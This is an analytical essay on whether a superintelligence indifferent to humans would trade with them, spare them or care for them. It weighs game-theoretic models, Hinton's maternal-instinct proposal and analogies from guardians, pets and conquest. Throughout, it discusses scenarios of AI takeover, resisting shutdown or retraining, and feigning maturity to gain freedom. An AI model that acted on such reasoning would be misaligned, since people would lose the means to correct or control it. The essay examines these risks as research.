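Ricardo's result does not cover bargains that one side cannot refuse. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, an essay on LessWrong, explains that the result compares trading with being left alone. If both sides are free to refuse, both gain, because neither would agree to a trade that left it worse off. The essay imagines a version of Ricardo's example in which the dictator of England conquers Portugal. The dictator would still give each country the work it was comparatively best at, because this produces the most,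 but the Portuguese might get nothing for it, since their alternative would be death.

Suppose a horse eats $5 worth of hay a day, and after motor vehicles arrive its work is worth only $3. The horse is still useful, but its owner loses $2 a day by keeping it and may sell it to a glue factory, which the horse is not free to refuse. Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* points out that the usual arithmetic of comparative advantage overlooks this possibility because it assumes that everyone's labour will continue to exist.

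People, unlike horses, own property that they can rent out. If a family lives off a field that could power machines worth far more to an AI than the family's labour, the AI might offer a high rent for it. The family could buy food elsewhere and live well without working. So people could prosper even if their labour became worthless, as long as the AI respected their property. Respect for property is one of the restraints that Hume thought the strong would have no reason to accept.

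### The price of a little sunlight

Yudkowsky disputes some people's hope that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. The Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. If an AI surrounded the Sun with panels to collect its energy, leaving a gap for the Earth would mean giving up that fraction of the energy. Yudkowsky compares this to the fortune of the businessman Bernard Arnault, which he puts at $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is about $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who could use it.

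To trade for the sunlight, people would have to use it to produce something the AI valued more than anything it could produce with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. Similarly, Arnault won't pay $77 for a biscuit he can buy elsewhere for less, even if he would get $77 worth of enjoyment from it.

A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive could live on 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI with even a faint wish to keep people alive could easily spare that much. Yudkowsky accepts this, and his argument is only about systems that don't care about people at all.

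The argument also assumes that some AI would want nearly all of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky expects this for two reasons. First, companies make more money from AI that works relentlessly on hard problems, so they will keep training it to be relentless. Second, if there are many superintelligences, only one of them needs to want unlimited energy. The AIs that want less might stop that one, since it would take their sunlight too, but they would not necessarily protect anyone else's.

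### How repeated dealings restrain people

Trade normally depends on each side being able to make the other regret cheating. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with a buyer and a seller with no court to enforce their deal. If the buyer pays and the seller delivers, each ends up with 3. If only one keeps the bargain, the cheat ends up with 5 and the other with 0. If neither does, each keeps what they had, which is worth 1.

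Each gains more by cheating, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. Both therefore cheat and end up with 1, when they could each have had 3. This is known as a prisoner's dilemma. In ordinary business, people escape it with enforceable contracts, because a cheat who has to pay damages gains nothing.

They can also escape it without a court if they expect to keep dealing with each other. Game theorists call this a repeated game. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a player values the next period's payoff relative to this one's. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 is worth 9 today if it comes next period and 8.1 if it comes the period after. A payoff of *x* in every period, starting now, is worth *x*/(1 − δ) in total.

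Suppose that the buyer and the seller both deal honestly until one of them cheats, after which neither ever trusts the other again. Economists call this a grim trigger. Honest dealing is worth 3/(1 − δ). A cheat gets 5 once and then 1 in every later period, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. So no court is needed if both players value the next deal at least half as much as the present one.

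But repeated dealing keeps both sides honest only if they don't know which deal will be their last. In the last deal, neither has a future to protect, so both cheat. Since they know this in advance, they have nothing to protect in the deal before it either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. The victim must also be able to make the cheat worse off, which Hume's creatures could not do. We don't yet know whether people could do it to a superintelligence.

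### Thompson's four cases

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) argues that a far more capable agent could often gain by helping weaker ones. Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, assumes a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own. He makes people weaker with each case and asks whether the AI would still take less than everything.

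**Credible sanctions.** People are at first strong enough to punish the AI, such as by fining it or limiting its electricity. It would rather steal zinc than buy it, but would rather buy it than be punished. The threat of punishment works only if the AI believes people would carry it out. If people lose 10 from a theft and would lose 4 by punishing it, they will punish it, so the AI buys its zinc. If they would lose 15 by punishing it, they will let the theft pass, so the AI steals. A government that expected more thefts might punish the first one even at a loss, to deter the others. But a superintelligence could probably evade any punishment, and Thompson later assumes that it can.

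If several equally strong superintelligences each control a different area, people cannot punish the local one, but they can move some of their zinc production to a rival's area. Taking everything would leave the local AI with less to take in later periods, so it may prefer to take a moderate share. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It works only if moving makes people better off, and he assumes that the rival steals less. People can't move a zinc mine, and they would gain nothing by moving if all the AIs stole equally or agreed to send refugees back.

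A single AI ruling people who have nowhere else to go still has a reason not to take everything they produce if it expects to rule them for a long time. If it takes everything today, they have little reason to produce zinc tomorrow. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure autocrat has an interest in his subjects' prosperity because he lives off what they produce.

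Let *S* be what the AI gains by seizing everything, *T* what it gains each period by taking a moderate share, and *s* what it gets in each later period after a seizure. Thompson assumes that *S* > *T* > *s*. Taking a moderate share for ever is worth *T*/(1 − δ), while seizing everything is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). The AI therefore holds back if

*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives *T* ≥ *S* − δ(*S* − *s*), and rearranging this gives

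δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

For example, suppose the AI could either seize 100 units of zinc at once and get only 2 in each later period, or take 10 every period. It will not seize the zinc if its discount factor δ is at least 90/98, or about 0.92. If a period is a year, this means the AI must value next year's zinc at least about 92% as much as this year's.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be this patient, because it can copy itself and has no natural lifespan. He warns against designing AI to care only about the near future, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure. In his model, a short-sighted AI is the one that seizes everything. But the model assumes that the AI can do this immediately. If a takeover needed years of preparation, a short-sighted AI would have little reason to begin one.

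A long life also doesn't guarantee a high δ. If the AI can invest what it seizes at a return of more than about 9% a year, 100 units now are worth more to it than the steady income in this example, unless that income grows too. Similarly, an almost perfectly patient AI, with a δ of 0.99, that sees a 10% chance each year of losing power will behave as if its δ were about 0.89 and seize everything.

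**Payment in advance.** In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. If people have already produced a large amount of zinc, it steals all of it. People who expect this produce only what they need for themselves and offer to make more if the AI pays first. Thompson adapts the idea from the economist Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in precolonial Africa. If buying the zinc is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 8, it will pay in advance as long as it values later delivery at least 80% as much as immediate delivery.

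Thompson calls this the bleakest of the four cases, although people who are paid for their zinc do better than people who are taxed for ever. The threat to stop producing is useless against an AI that can force people to work. It also protects only goods that people have yet to make, not land, sunlight or ore in the ground, which already exist.

### When the AI can replace people

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. But this depends on his assumption that *T* is greater than *s*, meaning that after a seizure the AI gets less each period than it would have by holding back. He justifies the assumption by comparative advantage. Even an AI that was better than people at making zinc might have more valuable things to do, so it would leave the zinc to them.

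Suppose instead that the AI can take over the mines and run them with robots. A seizure then no longer destroys its future income, because the AI doesn't need the people. The table, which is not from Thompson's paper, applies his formula to different values of *s*, with *S* = 100 and *T* = 10 as before, and compares the two choices for an AI with a δ of 0.95.

| Income per period after a seizure (*s*) | Lowest δ at which the AI holds back | Value of seizing if δ = 0.95 | Value of holding back if δ = 0.95 |
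|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 138 | 200 |
| 5 | 0.947 | 195 | 200 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 252 | 200 |
| 12 | None | 328 | 200 |
| 30 | None | 670 | 200 |

Once *s* exceeds *T*, the formula requires a δ above 1, which is impossible. The AI gets more by seizing everything, both in the first period and in every later one, so seizure is the better choice however patient it is. Patience strengthens the incentive to seize, because a more patient AI cares more about the later periods, in which it would be better off without people.

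Thompson discusses an AI that needs nothing from people. He says it would have little reason to steal, and that people could pay it to reduce any harm it did them by accident, such as pollution. But an AI with no use for human workers might still want the land and energy people use. It would then have a reason to steal, and people could offer it little that it couldn't take.

How soon this could happen depends mostly on robots. An AI without a body needs people to run its power stations and make its chips, and Salib and Goldstein note that people are still much better than machines at jobs such as folding laundry. As long as that lasts, an AI that attacked people would cut off its own supply of power and chips. But a patient AI could co-operate with people only until it had built enough robots to do this work.

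Even an AI that held back forever might leave people badly off. Suppose people would produce 100 if nobody took anything, and 1 less for every percentage point the AI takes. The AI gets the most by taking half. People then produce 50 and keep 25, a quarter of what they would have had without the AI. Thompson extends the model to slavery, arguing that a patient owner would feed, educate and heal its slaves if this made them more productive, and would avoid cruelty that made them less so.

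That argument protects only people whose work is worth more to the AI than their upkeep. The AI might pay for a child's schooling, because the child will work later, but it would have no reason to care for someone with advanced dementia. Thompson's cases are therefore some evidence against extinction, but they give little reason to expect the help with disease, ageing and poverty that people want from a superintelligence.

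### Systems that learned alone

The AI in Thompson's model correctly predicts how people will respond to what it does. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, doubt that current training methods would produce such an AI. Developers mostly train and test models on material that doesn't react to them, such as a fixed set of texts or exam questions. But once a system is released, people and other machines change their behaviour in response to it.

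The paper describes this using a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts in a series of steps. A function *P* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the agent's action. During training, *P* stays the same whatever strategy the agent learns, but after release it comes to depend on that strategy, because others see what the agent does and adapt. The more the agent exploits a pattern in its training data, the more reason others have to break that pattern.

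One of the paper's examples is a set of competing AI systems that book restaurant tables. Suppose each system reserves three tables for every party and cancels two at the last minute. If only one system did this, it would serve its users well. But if they all do it, a restaurant with 90 tables is fully booked when only 30 parties are coming, and many people are turned away while tables sit empty. Each system has done its task perfectly, and Trivedi and colleagues stress that this can happen even if every system is aligned with its instructions and values.

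Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a more capable system could not avoid this by predicting how everyone will react, because its release creates situations with no precedent in the data, people react to predictions about themselves, and there are too many possible combinations of reactions to work through. They also argue that competition will not weed out uncooperative systems. It favours co-operation when the same parties meet repeatedly and can recognise and punish cheats, but AI systems often deal with each other anonymously. Pricing programs have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, which is a kind of co-operation at the customers' expense.

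The paper makes a good case that skill at solitary tasks doesn't automatically bring skill at living with others. It is less convincing as a forecast about superintelligence, because developers can change their methods, for example by training and testing systems among partners who adapt. A superintelligence could also keep learning after its release. If it were powerful enough, it could impose the result it wanted without predicting everyone's reactions, so its failure to co-operate would hurt people much more than it hurt the AI.

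### Rights, contracts and the problem of trust

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. An AI is now its owner's property, and the owner can shut it down or rewrite its goals. If its goals differ from its owner's, it has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to shut it down before it can resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as another prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

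Neither side could make the other keep a promise not to attack, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. But an ordinary court could enforce a small contract, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for some computing time to use as it likes. In the model, each such deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each has gained 5,001, which is more than it could get by attacking.

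Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that it would generally only increase the number of deals required. But an endless series of deals worth 3 each is worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. If δ is 0.99, the whole series is worth only 300. Discounting matters less if deals are frequent, because δ applies to the time between one deal and the next. With one deal a day, a δ of 0.9994 per deal amounts to about 0.80 per year. The rights would therefore make peace more attractive if trade were frequent and large compared with what either side could seize.

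They would not remove the danger of war. In Salib and Goldstein's model, a side that keeps trading while the other attacks still gets nothing, when it could have had 1,000 by attacking too. So co-operation is not a dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the other side does), although Salib and Goldstein call it one. Each side should trade only if it trusts the other enough. Suppose both sides must decide now whether to attack, and will trade peacefully from then on if neither does. If the trade is worth 10,000 to each, a side does better to trade if it thinks the chance that the other will trade is more than one in six. If the trade is worth 6,000, the chance must be above one half, and if it is worth only 5,001, above about 99.9%.

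Two sides that both prefer peace could therefore still go to war out of fear. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig warns of a similar danger in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence* (2025). He argues that writers on AI risk have mostly worried about an AI that carries out its instructions in a harmful way, and have neglected the possibility that an AI might try to eliminate people because it sees them as a threat to its existence. He describes a situation in which people and an AI could each destroy the other, and concludes that trying to keep the AI under control might bring about the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

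Control can frighten an AI, but giving up control would make people more vulnerable without telling them anything about what the AI intended. Some forms of control, such as close monitoring, can also build trust, because people have less reason to strike first if they can see that the AI isn't preparing an attack. The danger in Totschnig's argument comes mainly from threats to shut down or rewrite an AI that has its own goals to protect, so it is greatest for misaligned systems. An aligned system might accept being shut down if people judged this necessary.

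*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) takes up Totschnig's warning and proposes treating a developing AI somewhat like a child. People would relax their control step by step as it matured, and eventually negotiate with it as an independent party. This relies on the AI coming to care about people or about fairness, as children usually do. Children inherit much of that capacity, but developers would have to create it in an AI. If an AI only pretended to have matured while it waited for more freedom, its developers would gradually give it that freedom.

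*Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests giving AI agents the autonomy they explicitly ask for, and eventually many of the rights that adults have, while acknowledging that this appears risky. An AI that had a legal way to pursue its goals would have less need to escape or deceive anyone. But the systems that asked for freedom might be those whose goals differed most from people's, and money and computing power would make them more dangerous if they later turned hostile.

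Salib and Goldstein's contracts have the same drawback. Every vaccine that people buy with computing time moves resources from people to the AI. They recognise that trade in resources protects people only until the AI has those resources. After that, people need work worth selling, and without it the rights give them no safety.

They mention that people could make peace last longer by building a system that would destroy whatever the AI wanted if it ever seized power. This lowers *S* in Thompson's formula. If the AI could seize only 20 instead of 100, with *T* = 10 and *s* = 2 as before, it would hold back at any δ above about 0.56 instead of 0.92. But a false alarm could also destroy things that people needed, and a superintelligence might disarm the system first.

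Contracts look most useful for AI systems that are capable enough to bargain but not strong enough to defy a court. A company keeps its contracts partly because the state is strong enough to make it do so. If a superintelligence were stronger than any state, a court could not enforce a ruling against it, and its promises to people would again depend on whether it cared about keeping them.

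## Do parents, guardians and pet owners show that the stronger can serve the weaker?

A purely selfish superintelligence would have little reason to look after people once it could replace them. But mothers look after babies, who have nothing to trade. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks developers should build superintelligent AI to care for people in the same way.

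### Hinton's proposal

Hinton made the proposal in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. He expects any smart agent to try to stay alive and gain more control. He thinks systems much smarter than people would find ways around any restrictions, so he doesn't expect technology companies to succeed in keeping them submissive. He said a baby controlling its mother is "the only model we have" of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He therefore wants AI to have something like maternal instincts, so that it still cares about people when it is far more capable than they are. He admitted that he didn't know how to do this technically (Egan, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*). Rogelberg (2025) quotes him as saying, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue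 AI models*.

Hinton gave a fuller version in an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. Evolution made mothers unable to bear the sound of a crying baby, rewarded them with hormones for being kind to it, and made them genuinely care. Developers would have to do the same for AI, so that it cared about people more than about itself. Such an AI could rewrite its own code to stop caring, but Hinton argues that it wouldn't want to, just as most mothers would refuse to turn off their maternal instincts because they know the baby would suffer. If one AI mother did turn against people, the others might restrain it. He said he had held this view for only a few months.

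The argument about rewriting code resembles Bostrom's claim that an agent with a friendly goal would keep it. At a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, Hinton himself later questioned whether developers could give AI a protective disposition that would last in a system able to change its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*. He doesn't rely on maternal instincts alone. That month he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

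Hinton complains that hardly anyone is working on the problem. He compares AI companies to the warring bands of apes from which humans evolved. Competition between those bands favoured loyalty to one's own group and nastiness to others, and he expects the race to build the smartest AI will likewise produce beings that aren't nice to people. He told an audience in New York that somebody who cared about humanity's future would try many ways of developing better beings instead of building one huge computer. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the talk in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*.

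A few researchers have suggested ways to build an AI that cares for people. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Hinton by proposing two hard-wired guardrails, submission to humans and empathy, according to illuminem. Hinton would reject the first. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) argues that a machine must be a child before it can be a mother, because people learn to care from many others while they are growing up. The machine would learn its caring disposition, which would be "instinct-like only in function", and once the machine was fully raised, its own reward could no longer change that disposition. This would protect good training from later corruption, but it would also make any mistake in the training permanent.

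### What a baby controls

A baby influences its mother but does not govern her. It can get milk by crying, but it can't choose where the family lives, and its mother will have it vaccinated even if it screams. An AI that treated people this way would respond to their distress but make all the important decisions itself. Hinton seems to accept this. In September 2026 he said that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control from people because "that's the way to get stuff done", as Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. So the mother is a model of care, and Hinton's talk of the baby controlling her is misleading.

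People might lose even the influence a baby has over its mother. A mother who is sure her baby is fed and safe may put in earplugs so that they can both learn to sleep through the night, and she does this because she cares. Asking whether she would like to stop being annoyed by crying is therefore different from asking whether she would like to stop caring, though Hinton treats the two questions as the same. An AI might similarly decide that people's protests were leading it to make worse decisions on their behalf, and make itself less sensitive to them. It would care as much as before, but people would have lost their only means of changing its mind.

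Babies also grow up, and a mother has succeeded when her child no longer needs her, whereas people would never catch up with a superintelligence. Hinton points out that mothers of disabled children still want them to do as well as they can, even when the children will never be as capable as their mothers. This is a good reason to think care can last without any prospect of equality, but it doesn't show how permanent dependence would affect everyone else.

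Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher, called Hinton's maternal model "the wrong way to frame it" at the same conference. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. A contributor to *Should we align AI with maternal instinct*, a discussion on LessWrong, thinks the care of a healthy, non-abusive mother may not be a terrible target, but wouldn't want humanity to remain an infant forever. The contributor also warns that developers would have to hit this target precisely, because it is close to a much worse one, a parent who uses the child for self-gratification.

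*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses another danger, that AI would spoil people and make them passive. It also points out that care is morally neutral, since members of a drug cartel care about their operation as much as aid workers care about theirs. An AI therefore has to care about the right things as well as care deeply.

### How dependable mothers are

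Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, calls Hinton's proposal sexist because it assumes that care is feminine and that self-sacrifice comes naturally to women. Hinton could answer by talking about devoted parents of either sex. Boran also objects that the idea of a "maternal instinct" is culturally loaded and fits poorly with how varied real mothers are. This is harder to answer because Hinton needs the instinct to be dependable.

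The biologist Robert Trivers explained in *Parent-Offspring Conflict* (1974) why even a devoted mother gives less than her child wants. A mother is equally related to all her children, but each child is only half as closely related to a full brother or sister as it is to itself. Suppose another month of nursing raises one child's chance of survival by *B* and lowers the chances of her other children, including those not yet born, by *C* in total. Natural selection favours mothers who continue while

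*B* > *C*,

but it favours children who demand milk while

*B* > *C*/2.

If *B* is 6 percentage points and *C* is 10, the mother will want to wean the child and the child will resist.

Even without genes to pass on, a superintelligence would have to divide its help among billions of people, many of whom would want more than an impartial carer would give them. People also want incompatible things. Hinton told Zhao that asking AI to align with human values is like asking someone to draw a line parallel to two lines that are at right angles to each other. A mother has the same problem when her children quarrel, and she usually overrules one of them.

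The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argues in *Mother Nature* (1999) that a human mother's commitment to a newborn depends on her circumstances, including her age and how much help she can expect from others. Mothers who could not cope have abandoned babies in large numbers. From 1756 to 1760, London's Foundling Hospital accepted every infant brought to it. Nearly 15,000 arrived, and fewer than a third lived long enough to become apprentices. Many of the mothers were desperately poor and hoped the hospital would save their child, so even strong feelings for a child don't guarantee that a parent will keep caring for it when doing so requires great sacrifice.

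A superintelligence would be unlikely to run out of food or money, but its care might depend on some other condition that happened to hold throughout its training, and people might discover this only when the condition changed. Mothers are also under social pressure to look after their babies, as Hinton noted at Ai4, so we can't tell from their behavior how well maternal instinct would work without that pressure.

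### Whether a computer could care

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. In Boran's summary of his argument, machines can at best simulate caring, and simulated caring doesn't guarantee how they will behave when their incentives change.

Experiments on animals suggest that care is more flexible than the word "instinct" implies. The psychologist Alison Fleming gave newborn rat pups to females that had never given birth. At first the females rejected the pups and sometimes buried them. After about five days they began licking the pups and crouching to nurse them, although they had no milk. University of Toronto Mississauga's *The mind of a mother* reports that exposure to a baby affects mothering in humans too. Care can also extend beyond offspring. According to Smithsonian Magazine, prairie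 voles may form lifelong bonds with their mates by reusing the brain circuits that make a female care for her young.

The findings in rats and voles show that care doesn't require pregnancy and isn't limited to one's own young. But evolution had already equipped these animals' mammalian brains for care, so the findings don't answer Thagard's argument. A better answer is that people need lasting protection, whatever produces it. A system whose final goal was people's welfare would protect them even when doing so harmed it, whether or not it had feelings. Thagard's argument doesn't show that only hormones can give an agent such a goal.

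Critics quoted in *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* agree with Thagard that a maternal AI is implausible, but they think the problem goes beyond biochemistry. They argue that simulated emotions, unlike a mother's care, are often strategic. A salesman may stop being warm to customers once they have paid, and until then he is hard to tell from a friend. This objection is more serious than the biochemical one because it would apply to a machine made of any material. It is also the ordinary alignment problem, which researchers can investigate better by testing AI models than by studying maternal biochemistry.

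The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects Hinton's premise that companies are creating beings. He says they are creating "interactive fiction", which Lichtenberg reports as a claim about inner states. If Marcus is right, talk of a caring AI may be only a metaphor. But a system with no inner life can still break into a computer or run a laboratory, so people would need it to act as though it cared.

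### Four other relationships

The table lists four relationships besides motherhood in which the stronger side looks after the weaker one, and what usually keeps it doing so.

| Relationship | What sustains the service | How it fails | Would it work on a superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian and ward | Courts, sometimes affection | Nobody checks the guardian | Only if a court could overrule it |
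| Professional and client | Licences, reputation, ethics | The client can't judge the advice | Only if people could compare results and leave |
| Owner and pet | Attachment | The owner's tastes harm the animal | Only if developers created the attachment |
| Conqueror and conquered | Need for workers or allies, law, conscience | The conqueror wants the land more | Need would probably fade as robots improved |

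Courts appoint guardians to make decisions for people who can't make their own, such as adults with severe dementia. In some ways a guardian resembles a superintelligence more than a mother does, because the ward may never recover and the guardian may be a stranger. Guardians have to report to the court, which can replace them.

In 2010 the United States Government Accountability Office examined 20 closed cases in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained a total of $5.4 million from 158 people. In 12 of the cases, courts had failed to oversee the guardian adequately. Its investigators also applied for guardian certification in four states under invented identities, one with a dead person's Social Security number, and succeeded or met the requirements in all four. The office had chosen cases in which something had gone wrong, and it could not say how common abuse was. But a superintelligence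 would probably be harder for courts to oversee than these guardians, who had ordinary intelligence and kept ordinary accounts.

A court that supervised a superintelligence might not understand its accounts and might have no way to dismiss it. Hinton's other AI mothers could supervise it instead. This would help if their faults were independent, so that a good majority could restrain one bad system. But if one company had trained them all in the same way, they might share the same fault.

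**Professionals.** Doctors and lawyers serve clients who know much less than they do. To measure the effect of this ignorance, Erin Johnson and M. Marit Rehavi's *Physicians Treating Physicians* (2016) compared births to doctors with births to similar women who weren't doctors. The mothers who were doctors were almost 10% less likely to have a caesarean. Obstetricians' financial incentives had a large effect on whether the other women had the operation, but little effect on whether the doctors did.

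Patients who could judge the obstetricians' advice got different treatment from those who couldn't. The obstetricians were not cheating most of their patients, and some may not have noticed that money was influencing them. Nobody would be able to judge all of a superintelligence's advice. Reputation could still help where results are visible. If two rival systems designed cancer drugs, hospitals wouldn't need to understand either design to compare how long patients lived. Reputation would help less with a decision people make only once, such as how to divide the resources of the solar system.

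Most pets do no useful work, yet Americans spend about $150 billion a year on them. The animal charity ASPCA estimates that US shelters killed about 607,000 dogs and cats in 2024. That is less than 0.5% of the number that Americans keep as pets. So attachment alone can sustain a great deal of care for animals that cannot demand it.

Pet owners are a less reassuring example, because they can harm animals they love. French bulldogs are popular partly because their flat faces and large eyes make them look like babies. In a study of British veterinary records, Dan O'Neill and colleagues (2021) found that the odds of a breathing disorder caused by a short skull were about 31 times as high in French bulldogs as in other dogs. The owners don't want their dogs to struggle for breath, but they are drawn to that kind of face, and breeders produce more of it. Similarly, a superintelligence might be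 attached to some feature of people, such as their gratitude, and reshape them to have more of it.

**Conquerors.** In 1503 the Spanish crown authorised a system that gave settlers on Hispaniola the labour of the island's Taíno people, on condition that the settlers protected them and taught them Christianity. The settlers needed these workers, but many hoped to get rich quickly. Estimates of the Taíno population in 1492 range from about 100,000 to several million. A count in 1514 found about 26,000, and in 1548 the chronicler Gonzalo Fernández de Oviedo doubted that 500 were left. Disease, overwork and violence had killed most of them, and the settlers had brought in enslaved Africans to replace them.

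Legal duties did not protect the Cherokee much better. In 1831 Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that the relation of Native American nations to the United States resembled "that of a ward to his guardian". In 1838 soldiers began forcing the Cherokee off their land, and by a common estimate about 4,000 of some 16,000 died. The government also held land in trust for individual Native Americans, and in 2009 it agreed to pay $3.4 billion to settle a lawsuit over its mismanagement of their accounts. The lawsuit succeeded because the stronger side had courts that could rule against it, but the settlement came too late for most of the people whose money had gone missing.

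Conquerors have occasionally served the people they defeated. After the Second World War the United States occupied Japan, sent it roughly $2 billion in aid and ended the occupation in 1952. Some Americans acted from conviction, but their government also wanted a prosperous ally against the Soviet Union. A superintelligence with equally powerful rivals might want human allies for a similar reason, as long as people had something to contribute, but one without rivals would not need them.

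### Bees and orangutans

The way people treat wild animals can also be read as good news. People could wipe out honeybees, but they protect them because bees pollinate crops. They mostly avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton. Other species also benefit from peace. Ethiopian wolves walk among herds of gelada monkeys without attacking the young. Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues reported in 2015 that the wolves caught rodents in 67% of their attempts among the monkeys, compared with 25% elsewhere. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them, because most relationships between species turn out that way.

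Becoming more capable can give an AI a reason to destroy others, even though it also makes cooperating with them or avoiding them easier. The hopeful argument relies on these easier alternatives to keep destruction from becoming more likely. Suppose, for example, that an AI wants some land where people live. Removing them would use resources worth 50 to the AI, and the land is worth only 20, so it leaves them alone. If it becomes ten times as capable and removing them uses resources worth only 5, it gains by removing them. Greater ability would protect the people only if it also gave the AI an equally good substitute for the land.

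This is roughly what happened to orangutans. They are better than people at living in a rainforest, but that hasn't given them a place in the human economy. Maria Voigt and colleagues (2018) estimated that Borneo lost 148,500 orangutans between 1999 and 2015. Companies cleared their forests for timber and plantations, and hunters killed many in the forests that remained. The companies didn't have to hate orangutans to take the land, since they had a use for it and the orangutans couldn't stop them.

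A rule that all dealings must be voluntary would not have solved the problem. Somebody could offer an orangutan a pile of fruit in return for leaving its forest, and it might take the fruit without understanding what it was giving up. People could make the same kind of mistake in a deal with a superintelligence. To protect them, the rule would have to exclude deals that were bad for them. Somebody would then have to identify those deals and care about preventing them, and the superintelligence might be the only one able to identify them.

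Being useful to people doesn't guarantee an animal a good life. House cats get regular food and medicine, and many are probably better off than wild cats. Chickens are among the most numerous birds in history because they are so useful, but people kill more than 70 billion of them a year, most when they are only weeks old.

Some people care about wild animals for their own sake, and this can be enough to save a species. There were a few hundred mountain gorillas in the 1980s. After decades of work by rangers, vets and local communities, partly paid for by tourists, there are now more than 1,000. Most of humanity did nothing for them, so even a slight or uneven concern for people might lead a superintelligence to preserve humanity. But preserving a species takes much less than curing its diseases, and few people try to cure the diseases of gorillas in general.

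### What the comparisons can establish

A more capable agent can serve a weaker one, as a mother does when she gives up years of sleep for a severely disabled child. The orthogonality thesis already allowed for such agents in theory, and mothers and pet owners show that at least one process, evolution, has produced some. A caring superintelligence is therefore possible in principle.

None of this gives us a probability. Most of the species that people have encountered still exist, but every species of the other great apes, our nearest relatives, is endangered or critically endangered. We have no good reason to treat a superintelligence's relationship with people as a random draw from either group.

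We would learn little about AI from more examples of the stronger caring for the weaker, because the carers are nearly all humans or other mammals, whose brains evolution shaped in similar ways. Developers make AI by a different process, which might produce more dependable care than evolution did, or none at all. To judge a particular system, we would need to know whether it keeps caring for people when doing so conflicts with its other goals, and whether anyone could still overrule it if it stopped.

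## What happens when people of unequal intelligence cooperate?

Parents and pet owners look after beings much less able than themselves. Adults differ much less in ability, but economists can measure how often they cooperate in laboratory games that pay them for the points they earn. The players are strangers who never learn who their partners are, so we learn little about care from these experiments. They mainly show the extent to which more intelligent people cooperate out of self-interest, which is what humanity would have to rely on if a superintelligence didn't care about people.

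### Groups sorted by test score

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, sorted people into groups by intelligence test score. People in each group then played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with one another. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 48 points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the other player gets 12. After each round there is a 75% chance of another round with the same partner, so a game lasts about four rounds on average. Each player then starts a new game with a new partner.

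*Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2014) reports earlier results from 130 players at the University of Warwick, 66 in higher-scoring groups and 64 in lower-scoring ones. Both kinds of group cooperated about equally often at the start, but cooperation then became almost universal in the higher-scoring groups and declined in the lower-scoring ones. Over all the games, the higher scorers cooperated in the opening round nearly 80% of the time, compared with just over 50% for the lower scorers. The economists estimate that by the last five games, about half of the lower scorers were always defecting, compared with almost none of the higher scorers.

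The groups gradually diverged because small differences added up. When a partner had just cooperated, higher scorers were about 20% more likely to cooperate in return, which gave the partner more reason to keep cooperating.

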